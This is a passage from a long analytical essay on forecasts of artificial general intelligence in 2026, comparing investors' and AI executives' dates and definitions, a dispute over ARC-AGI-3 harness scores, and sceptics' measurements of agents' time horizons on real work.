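| 8 hours | 4 | 2028 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 |
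| 2,000 hours | About 12 | 2034 | Early 2033 | Early 2030 |
| 200,000 hours | About 18.6 | 2037 | Late 2036 | Early 2032 |

Their arithmetic is roughly right, though the middle date is about a year late. The pace in the last column is close to one the AI Futures Project later adopted. In April it shortened its estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, as the Korean commentator Jason Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?").

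The starting length affects the dates much less than the doubling time does. If agents could really work for only 15 minutes in January 2026, every date at the seven-month pace would be seven months later. Each extra month of doubling time delays the day-long task by four months and the century-long task by more than a year and a half, which is why the two columns differ by a year in the first row and by almost five years in the last.

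Measurements since then have exceeded both columns. In May, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Lee. Starting from half an hour in January, the horizon would reach that length in the summer of 2027 if it doubled every seven months, and near the end of November 2026 if it doubled every four. The figure comes from one early version of one model, and Grady and Huang's half hour was a round guess, so it would be a mistake to calculate a new doubling time from the two. Still, their day-long task now looks more likely to come early than late.

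It isn't clear whether the 30 minutes refer to a person's working time or an agent's. METR counts the time a skilled person would need, but the 31 minutes in the recruiting story are the agent's working time. A human recruiter would need far longer, probably more than a day, to sort hundreds of profiles and look into more than 50 speakers. If the story shows what agents could reliably do in January 2026, they had already passed the 2028 milestone. If agents could reliably do only what takes a person half an hour, the story shows an unusually lucky run.

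"Reliably" is also unclear without a success rate. For illustration, if METR's curve has a slope of b = 1, a model that succeeds half the time on twelve-hour tasks succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. An investor who accepts 50% success and a hospital that requires 99% might both ask for reliable agents but mean task lengths that differ about a hundredfold.

Extending the line to a century also assumes that the doubling time stays constant through 18 or 19 doublings. But money, electricity and chips may not keep pace, or AI may speed up its own development. The extension also assumes that a 200,000-hour task is the same kind of thing as a two-hour task. METR can time an afternoon's work, such as fixing a program, by paying someone to do it. Nobody can time one person on a task that takes a century, and organizations divide jobs of that size into smaller ones.

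Grady and Huang's own examples of a century's work can be divided this way. One is cross-referencing 200,000 clinical trials, which would take about a century of working time at an hour per trial. But a thousand agents with one-hour horizons could read 200 trials each. Only the part that can't be split, such as deciding what all the findings mean together, would need a longer horizon. Large numbers of agents with short horizons could therefore provide much of the value that Grady and Huang expect from agents with century-long horizons, well before horizons grow that long.

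### A forecast of two words

Benaich runs Air Street Capital, a venture firm that invests in young AI companies. He has published the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, since 2018, and the 2026 edition came out on 8 October. Each edition ends with forecasts for the next twelve months, which are graded in the following edition. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) has nine forecasts, and the full text of the last one is "AGI 2027."

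The prediction of AGI in 2027 comes with no definition of AGI and little explanation. Lee found only the statement that AI progress is so fast that AGI is expected that year. Benaich has collected evidence of fast progress. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, while researchers set the tasks and supervised. Within months, models were approaching maximum scores on tests meant to challenge them for years. But without a definition of AGI, nobody can work out from the speed of progress when it will arrive.

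Benaich's other forecasts are much more careful. One is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a new model. Another is that an autonomous AI team will choose its own research agenda and, given the same time and computing power, beat human-led research on models. Benaich includes both in his launch essay, along with a forecast about cyberdefense products, but leaves out the AGI forecast. He also writes there that sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement "remains to be demonstrated" and that he wants to see agents develop scientific taste. So he expects AGI in 2027 while treating learning on the job and research judgment as abilities AI still has to show. He may believe both will come within the year. If they don't and he still says AGI has arrived, he must be using a loose definition.

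The grading rules in State of AI Report (2026) require every forecast to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The forecast "AGI 2027" has a deadline, although even that could mean the start or the end of the year. It doesn't name an event, since AGI might "arrive" when a laboratory builds it, when the public can use it or when most experts agree that it exists. It also has no threshold. By Grady and Huang's definition, AGI arrived nine months before Benaich published the forecast, so the forecast was already true. By the scored definition of Hendrycks and his co-authors, it would be false if models had no long-term memory at the end of 2027. Whoever grades the forecast in October 2027 will have to choose a definition after the results are known, and that choice could decide the grade.

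The Hong Kong news site etnet wrote in *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」* that the report predicts AGI beyond the broad level of human intelligence, but Benaich's two words set no such standard. A company that planned around etnet's version would prepare for a far more powerful system than a company that read the same words with Sequoia's definition in mind.

Last year's forecasts show why a numerical threshold helps. Of the ten, the 2026 edition counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. One of the wrong forecasts was that a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales from purchases made by AI agents, and that spending on advertising for such agents would reach $5 billion. Agents did buy things, but the evidence came nowhere near establishing either figure. A vaguer forecast, such as "AI shopping will take off", could have been counted as right on the same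 facts.

The partly right forecasts are more debatable. Benaich predicted that President Trump would issue an order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order against those laws, but the Court made no such ruling. Another forecast was that a cyberattack would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. The UN Security Council discussed AI risks in September, but no cyberattack triggered the discussion. The ten forecasts score 45% with half credit for the five partial results, and 20% if only full successes count. For all 69 graded forecasts since 2018, the figures are 57% and 48%.

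The State of AI Report acknowledges that it grades its own forecasts and invites readers to be suspicious of the partial grades. This openness is valuable, and few investors do anything similar. Readers can check the grades by comparing the original wording with what happened, but this is hard when the wording is vague. For example, the first edition forecast that deep learning, the method behind today's models, would keep dominating the discussion "without major alternatives appearing". A year later, the report marked this partly right and said it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

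Lee offers two possible defenses of Benaich. The forecast may be a flourish for the report's tenth anniversary in 2027 rather than a measurement. And because experts disagree about what AGI is, leaving it undefined could be more honest than choosing a definition that determines the answer. The second defense has some force, but Benaich could have named a definition without claiming it was the only correct one. For example, he could have predicted that by 31 December 2027 an AI agent would finish at least half of a published set of week-long professional jobs without help, as judged by people who hire for those jobs. People who rejected that definition of AGI could still have agreed on whether the prediction came true.

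### A year of delays

Cahn, at the same firm as Grady and Huang, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *AI in 2026*, Cahn (2025) predicted that 2026 would bring delays to both data centers and AGI, but that companies and consumers would adopt AI faster than ever. People in Silicon Valley had often talked of AGI in 2027, but he saw them retreat from that date after June 2025. He considered podcast interviews with the researchers Richard Sutton, Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever the turning point. He wrote that the new consensus was the 2030s "at earliest".

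He was reporting a change of mood and didn't define AGI or offer a calculation. The mood did briefly go his way. In February 2026 the *AI 2027* group moved its likely date for AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). But in April Kokotajlo made his median date for the automated coder more than a year earlier, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, as Lee records. The automated coder is an earlier milestone than AGI, so these dates don't contradict Cahn's, but they do show that the retreat he expected to spread beyond Silicon Valley had partly reversed within four months.

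Cahn's case for delays in construction was more concrete. A data center takes about two years to build, so projects announced in 2024 were due in 2026, and he doubted that suppliers could keep up. The chip manufacturer TSMC had raised its revenue by 50% since 2022 but its capital spending by only 10%, and builders also depended on generators, cooling units and skilled workers. Delays did follow, but at least some came from local opposition rather than the shortage of parts he expected. Benaich cites a count by Data Center Watch of at least 45 American projects, worth almost $68 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026.

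Cahn's most accurate forecast has been about adoption. He was right that AI companies could grow very fast while people were pushing back their dates for AGI. When he wrote, he estimated that the AI industry's revenue from end users was tens of billions of dollars a year. By Benaich's figures, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone then rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer. Annualized revenue projects a recent period over a whole year, so the two companies had not earned $105 billion in twelve months.

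### Jobs and takeoff

In his best-known forecast, Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, says AI will be able to do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs. In interviews in 2025, he put this about five years away. If all jobs were the same size, that would be 64% of all work. This counts as "most" work, so a system that did it better than people and without supervision would come close to AGI under OpenAI's charter.

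Khosla's numbers make his forecast easier to test than Benaich's, although someone would still have to list the tasks in each job and decide what counts as doing them. The forecast covers what AI will be able to do and leaves its effect on employment open. If AI does 80% of a job, one person can in principle handle five times as much of it, so an employer could either cut four out of five positions or produce five times as much. Khosla Ventures invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, before almost any other venture firm.

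In August 2025, David Sacks, a co-founder of the firm Craft Ventures who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued on X that the "doomer" forecasts had been wrong. He said these forecasts relied on a rapid takeoff in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he saw several companies with models of similar strength that kept overtaking one another.

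The race has stayed close. In October 2026 Benaich counted three companies at the front, with Anthropic ahead on one ranking and Google on another. But Sacks declared the forecasts wrong before they were due. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, places its takeoff in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they thought it was closer to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The slower pace is a reason to expect a later takeoff, but it doesn't show that there will be none.

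A close race doesn't rule out a takeoff either, because several companies could automate their research at about the same time and stay level. Sacks's observation is better evidence about whether a single company will end up with all the power than about how fast the whole group will move.

| Investor | What the forecast is about | Date | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grady and Huang, Sequoia Capital | AGI as the ability to figure things out | Here since about the end of 2025 | Startups that sell agents |
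| Benaich, Air Street | AGI, without a definition | 2027 | Young AI companies, many with specialized models |
| Cahn, Sequoia | AGI, without a definition | 2030s at the earliest | The same firm as Grady and Huang |
| Khosla, Khosla Ventures | AI able to do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs | About 2030 | An early holding in OpenAI, and other startups |
| Sacks, Craft Ventures | A rapid takeoff by one self-improving model | None; he saw no sign of it in August 2025 | Startups, and a government post at the time |

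### What a venture fund earns from

A venture fund buys shares in young companies and makes money if it later sells them for more. Most companies disappoint, so the fund's return usually depends on one or two. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and gets 10% of each. Fourteen fail, five return what the fund paid and one grows to $3 billion. New shares sold to later investors have reduced the fund's stake in that company to 7%, which is worth $210 million. With the $25 million from the other five, the fund has turned $100 million into $235 million, before fees. If the best company had reached only $300 million, the fund would have ended with $46 million.

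AGI isn't part of this sum and matters only through its effect on the companies the fund owns, which can be good or bad. In February 2026, after Anthropic released tools that let Claude do legal, financial and marketing work, software companies lost almost $285 billion in market value in two weeks. Their shares later recovered sharply. According to Benaich, agents may weaken an established company, enlarge its market or help a competitor replace it, and investors have to decide long before revenue shows which.

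His own holdings illustrate this. He names Wayve (AI for driving), Sereact (robots) and Profluent (protein design). Better general models might make their products cheaper to develop, but a true AGI might also do their work without them. Air Street invests $500,000 to $10 million at a time, as Benaich states in *State of AI Report*, so it needs a few small companies to become large ones, whatever happens with AGI. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, which summarizes the 2025 edition, mentions that he acknowledged conflicts of interest without specifying them.

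Startups can supply the growth a fund needs without AGI. Benaich reports that among companies with annualized revenue between $1 million and $20 million, those built around AI grew 256% in a year at the 75th percentile, compared with 90% for those that had added AI to existing software. He warns that this doesn't prove AI causes the faster growth, though he suspects it does. Cahn makes a similar case based on demand from large companies, which have struggled to build their own AI systems and, in his view, are turning to startups out of frustration.

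Sequoia's partners can disagree so widely about AGI because the firm can invest in the same companies on either view. Grady and Huang tell founders that agents can now do the work, so they should build products that sell that work. Cahn tells founders that no sudden leap will do the work for them, so the next stage will take effort and endurance. He also says the best startups are growing faster than ever. The partners have a strong financial reason to be optimistic about startups but hardly any to agree on when AGI will arrive, so their differences in definition and temperament remain visible.

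Being wrong about the date of AGI also costs an investor little. The hypothetical fund loses at most $5 million on a company that fails, but missing the one company worth $3 billion would have cost it most of its return. Investors therefore benefit from taking bold possibilities seriously. They also have reason to publish bold essays, because founders often choose between several offers of money and may prefer an investor who believes in what they are building. An investor can do both without thinking AGI in 2027 is more likely than not.

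A fund's profits can depend more on its companies' place in the industry than on its partners' beliefs about AGI. On the Big Technology Podcast, Cahn discussed how the pursuit of AGI keeps the largest companies spending on data centers. He had earlier warned that much of the equipment in them could be outdated if AGI came late, a loss that would fall on the companies that own it. Startups that rent computing power would benefit, since excess capacity tends to lower prices. An investor in those startups can therefore profit from other people's belief that AGI is near, even while doubting it.

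## Dates and claims from the heads of AI and chip companies

The people who run AI companies see new models months before investors or customers do, and they know which research has worked, so their forecasts of AGI may reflect information that outsiders lack. These executives also have more to gain or lose from what the public believes.

### Demis Hassabis's changing dates

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis told WSJ Magazine that he expected AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. The profile, which Mint also published as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, put his estimate from earlier in the year at three to five years. Other outlets had reported longer estimates, and the Free Press Journal (2026) says it is disputed how his estimates have changed, though reading the interviews themselves clears up most of the confusion.

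In May 2023 Demis Hassabis, the CEO of Google DeepMind, said AGI could be "just a few years" away, as Bove reported in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (2023). In January 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that it was "probably three to five years away", according to Kantrowitz's newsletter. By April TIME was reporting his estimate as five to ten years. In June he put the chance of reaching AGI in the next five to ten years at perhaps 50%, in an interview covered by Yeniçağ in *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. In December he told Axios that AGI was five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and he gave Kantrowitz the same figure at Davos in January 2026.

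At the same Davos meeting, he shared a stage with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The moderator reminded him that a year earlier he had given a 50% chance by the end of the decade, and he replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. His two Davos answers are consistent if "five to ten years" is the span in which he expected the odds to reach 50%, as his wording in June suggests, because five years from January 2026 is the end of 2030.

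After that his estimates got shorter. In India in February he said "maybe in the next five to eight years" (CEOInterviews, *Demis Hassabis on AGI*), and in April he saw a "very good chance" within five (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*). In May he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but thought 2029 possible (Axios, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He told a Stanford audience 2030, plus or minus a year (McDowell, 2026). That was roughly three to five years away in May, so it is probably the estimate cited in WSJ Magazine. *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, The AI Corner's newsletter summary of a Semafor interview, gives a wider range from July.

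| When Hassabis spoke | His estimate | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Could be "just a few years" | Unclear |
| January 2025 | Probably 3 to 5 years | 2028 to 2030 |
| April 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| June 2025 | Perhaps 50% within 5 to 10 years | Even odds between 2030 and 2035 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| January 2026, to Kantrowitz | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
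| January 2026, with Amodei | Stands by 50% by the end of the decade | Even odds by about 2030 |
| February 2026 | Maybe 5 to 8 years | 2031 to 2034 |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within 5 years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| July 2026 | 2 to 5 years | 2028 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

In the spring, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI forecasts, compared Hassabis's January forecast of five to ten years with his May forecast of 2030, and sided with the longer one (*Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus, 2026). The comparison slightly overstates the difference, since Hassabis had also stood by even odds for about 2030 in the same week that he gave the longer forecast. But the end of his range has since moved earlier, from 2036 in January to 2029 by October.

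Hassabis told WSJ Magazine, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." That is true of 2026, but his predicted dates had moved later during 2025, and his October range lies inside the one he gave in January 2025. The October range is also close to the 2010 forecast of his co-founder Shane Legg, who predicted that AGI would take 20 years.

### What is still missing

Hassabis's definition of AGI, which requires every human cognitive ability, is among the strictest in the industry. In January he said this included the creativity of Einstein, Picasso and Mozart, and he added physical intelligence, giving elite athletes as his example. He said robots were still a long way off.

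In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Hassabis said that today's models don't keep learning from experience, and that they need better long-term planning and better memory, including a way to store only what matters. He thought closing these gaps would probably take one or two more big breakthroughs on top of larger models. In April he added that models lack consistency, because a model that solves a hard problem can still fail an elementary one if its wording changes slightly. On stage with Amodei, he also said that inventing a good hypothesis is much harder than testing an existing one.

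In April all of this was still to be done, yet six months later he gave an earlier date. He may have good reasons. He told Axios that he was encouraged by how well agents now work and more confident that the industry was on the right technical path. But agents were already improving quickly when he made the list, and nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come. He may also have loosened his definition. The October profile describes AGI as the full cognitive range of the human brain, and if athletes no longer count, the date is earlier partly because the target is easier.

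### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed a test of whether an AI system can invent theories. In February, he suggested training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes the version in the October profile, which limits the training knowledge to 1901 and asks for Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

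The cut-off stops the system from repeating an existing explanation of relativity. Today's models were trained on many textbooks that explain the theory, so a good explanation from them doesn't show that they could have discovered it. The choice of year also matters, because by 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. A system trained up to that year would start with his best clue.

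The test would be hard to run fairly. Much less text exists from before 1911 than companies now use for training, so a system might fail because it had too little training data. The graders would also need to limit the number of attempts, because they already know the answer. If a system wrote 10,000 theories and one was right, the graders would have done the hardest part by picking it out.

Passing this test fairly would be extraordinary, but almost no physicist could do it either. A system could therefore fail the test and still do most office work better than people. Waiting for a system to pass would tell a company little about when AI will change its business.

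### "A little bit provocative"

At Google's developer conference in May, Hassabis said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity usually means a point at which AI improves itself faster than people can understand or control. At Stanford he explained that he had meant the era around the arrival of AGI, which is a weaker claim. He said society needed to hear it because there wasn't long to prepare. He told Axios that he had used "a little bit provocative" terms partly to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously.

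This admission is about his wording. He gave the 2030 date in ordinary language and with a margin of error, so it would be unfair to dismiss the forecast as showmanship. His other comments are also more balanced than the singularity line. In April he called AI "a bit overhyped" for the coming year and still underappreciated over ten. The singularity line, which is what most people heard, reflects only the ten-year view.

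### Amodei and the coding loop

Amodei's dates have been earlier than Hassabis's. At Davos in January 2025 he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, so by early 2028 at the latest. In Paris soon afterwards he predicted a model in 2026 or 2027 that could do everything a human can, at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields. When the moderator at Davos read this prediction back to him a year later, he said he didn't think it would turn out to be "that far off".

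He expected progress to be so quick because models that are good at coding and AI research help build the next generation, which is better still at both. Some of his engineers had already stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish, which would mean by January 2027. How fast the rest followed would depend on things AI can't easily speed up, such as making chips and training the models. He could imagine it taking a few years but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

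Hassabis agreed with Amodei about coding but objected that a computer can check code and mathematics, whereas someone has to make a new chemical compound in a laboratory to find out whether it works. The two men disagree more about how much of science can be done and checked inside a computer than about how good the models are. If Amodei is right about engineers and Hassabis is right about laboratories, AI could transform software well before it can do chemistry at the level of a Nobel laureate.

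### Altman, Musk, Huang and Achiam

In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in a blog post that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". That spring TIME reported that he expected it within President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August he told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term. By the end of the year he had told Kantrowitz that it was underdefined and that he wished everyone could agree that we had "whooshed by" it on the way to superintelligence.

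The doubts about the term are reasonable, but they help OpenAI. If people agreed that AGI had already arrived, the company would have reached its founding goal without anyone checking its systems against the definition in its charter. When Kantrowitz put the idea to Hassabis, Hassabis answered, "I'm sure he does wish that," and said AGI should not become a marketing term.

In April 2024, Elon Musk, whose AI company makes the Grok models, set a very demanding standard for AGI: AI smarter than the smartest human. He expected it probably in 2025, and within two years at most. Analytics Drift reports that he moved the date to 2026 when 2025 ended.

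Jensen Huang's answers about AGI have depended on the definition. In March 2024 he said that if AGI meant passing the tests people take, AI would get there within five years. Two years later the podcaster Lex Fridman defined it instead as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang said that AGI had been achieved, but a headline saying so would leave out the qualifications a business most needs to know. He pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to last, and imagined an agent creating an app that became hugely popular for a short time. He gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building Nvidia.

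Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, made the mildest version of the claim in August 2026. According to a16z's summary of his conversation with Jaffee, he thinks most people have quietly adapted to abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years ago, and that the biggest changes may come gradually. Like Andreessen's point about the Turing test, this could explain why AGI's arrival would go largely unnoticed, but it isn't evidence that AGI has arrived.

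| Speaker | When | Claim | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | Within two to three years | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks |
| Amodei | Early 2025 | 2026 or 2027 | Everything a human can do, at Nobel level in many fields |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Not "that far off" | The same |
| Altman | January 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build it | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" |
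| Altman | By April 2025 | Before January 2029 | OpenAI's economic definition |
| Altman | Late 2025 | Wishes people agreed it had "whooshed by" | Calls the term underdefined |
| Musk | April 2024 | Probably 2025, within two years | Smarter than the smartest human |
| Musk | After 2025 passed | 2026 | Not clear |
| Huang | March 2024 | Within five years | Passes the tests people take |
| Huang | November 2025 | "We are already there" | Not clear |
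| Huang | March 2026 | Achieved | Can build a billion-dollar company, even a short-lived one |
| Achiam | August 2026 | Society may have entered an AGI era | Not clear |

### A claim that rests on a test

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for its new flagship model, says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate good models from better ones. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared an AGI era based on that score. ARC Prize, the foundation that built the test, also ran Astra with its own standard software and got 62.7%.

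ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished a level as the human baseline. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with that baseline, so unnecessary actions lower the score. ARC Prize says humans can solve every game, but that doesn't mean each person can solve all of them. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

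Astra's two scores come from the same model and differ because of the harness, the software around the model. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A person in that position would have to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and brief notes, and would eventually lose the start of the list.

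The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning between moves. It also uses a setting called compaction, which summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for every level of reasoning effort, which is how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
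|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning mostly helps in the standard harness but makes almost no difference with the adapter. With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scores 34 points higher than it does at maximum effort in the standard harness. Astra seems able to work out the games easily, but it seems to lose most of its points when it has to decide for itself what to remember.

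The adapter's score is fairer for comparing a model with a human player, because people also keep their thoughts from one move to the next, and the adapter is closer to how OpenAI's own products work. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it gives them all the same bare interface, as ARC Prize argued to The Decoder in the summer. The foundation also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, and 62.7% falls short of that.

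Comparing scores from the two harnesses gives a misleading picture of progress. OpenAI's announcement sets Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about Astra's harness. But Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement. When OpenAI turned on its two settings for Sol in July, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, so the settings alone can't explain Astra's result.

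ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. But with the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation called this a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test this on one kind of skill, with fixed rules, a definite goal and no surprises from outside. They don't show whether a system could learn a job over several months, which is the ability at the top of Hassabis's list.

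Other results also count against reading 99.9% as AGI. Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5, an older model from Anthropic, cleared every level, up from a score of 30.2%, according to TNW. If clearing the games were enough for AGI, Opus 5 with that harness would qualify too. Astra also barely beat Sol on a broad measure, the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scoring 61.2 to Sol's 60.9 in OpenAI's own table. It did much better than Sol on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, but still scored only 41.4%.

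OpenAI also changed five figures in the announcement after publishing it, some of them more than once, according to Fortune's comparison of saved copies. OpenAI told the magazine that most evaluation scores vary by a few points with the model version and setup. This variation is a good reason not to base a plan on launch-day figures.

### What insiders know and what they gain

Company heads know the results of unfinished training runs and how their own staff use unreleased models. When Amodei says that some of his engineers no longer write code, he is reporting something he can see. But this advantage covers a short period. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the public can use almost everything at the frontier "with a delay of just a few months". A company head may therefore know a lot about the next model and much less about 2029. Hassabis and Amodei both had inside knowledge of a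 leading company, yet they gave different dates at Davos.

The heads of AI and chip companies have no special knowledge of how fast hospitals or banks will adopt AI, or of whether two definitions of AGI are the same. On those questions, they are intelligent observers with a large financial interest.

At Stanford, Hassabis called some of his rivals "way too certain" and suggested that some of their messages might be aimed at raising money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, can pay for DeepMind out of its profits, so he has less need to impress outside investors than the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. But he also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion this year, and its investors presumably like to hear that AI will soon do great science.

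A near date can also help a company attract and keep researchers, who may want to be where AGI gets built. Over the summer, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic. In August Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His memo said that AGI felt "close at hand", according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Business Standard's *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist* reports that Google's flagship model was overdue at the time and that several more senior engineers left the same day. Hassabis may well have meant what he said about AGI, but it was also a flattering explanation for the reshuffle.

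The heads of AI and chip companies have different motives for their views on regulation. Hassabis argues that because AGI is near, we need safety testing and quick, adaptable rules that the leading laboratories help to write. This would give his own company influence over the rules. He also thinks that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Huang thinks AGI has already been achieved and opposes the slowdown that Amodei wants. Nvidia sells the chips that everyone in the race needs, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

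A forecast isn't wrong just because the person making it benefits from being believed. Readers can't know anyone's motives, but they can more easily notice when someone says something that doesn't help him. Hassabis has said that, given a magic wand, he would have had scientists build AGI together in a research facility like CERN, even if it arrived ten years later. He has also said that today's methods probably need another breakthrough or two, which is awkward for the head of an AI laboratory to tell customers. These remarks and Huang's admission about Nvidia deserve more weight than the remark about the singularity.

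## The sceptics' case that AGI is not near

Most people who doubt that AGI is near accept that AI improved a great deal in 2026. They doubt that success on tests carries over to ordinary work, or that the methods behind today's models can lead to a system that does everything a person can. One of these doubts can be right even if the other is wrong. Some sceptics still expect progress that is very fast by any normal standard.

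### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries, expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology. But in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published on 21 November 2026, he argues that the best-known charts of AI progress badly overstate what AI can do at work and how fast it is improving there. His evidence comes from two companies with a strong incentive to make their agents look good.

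A time horizon on real work is based on a company's records of what its staff asked agents to do, rather than on a fixed set of tasks like METR's. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. A horizon can be calculated from the success rates in these groups, much as it is in METR's tests. The September data covered January to July, and OpenAI's November report extended the series to October. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

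From these records, Naam gets an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

He compares this with what the public charts imply. Among the models METR has tested, each gain of about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon, so people use the index to estimate horizons for newer models. Such estimates come to roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times their real-work figures. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index and estimated 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models. Naam puts the original *AI 2027* scenario at more than 100 times the real-work figures.

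A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, though. If the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks doubled every four months, as METR's horizons recently have, it would reach nine hours by the middle of 2028. Naam's second claim therefore matters more than the size of the gap. He finds that from June to October OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, so it is falling further behind both.

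The percentages OpenAI published in November allow a rough check. The last two rows below come from drawing METR's type of curve through the two success rates, using typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
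| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these numbers, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. So whether real work is falling behind the benchmark depends heavily on which success rate is used. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted OpenAI's rates and this calculation uses them unadjusted.

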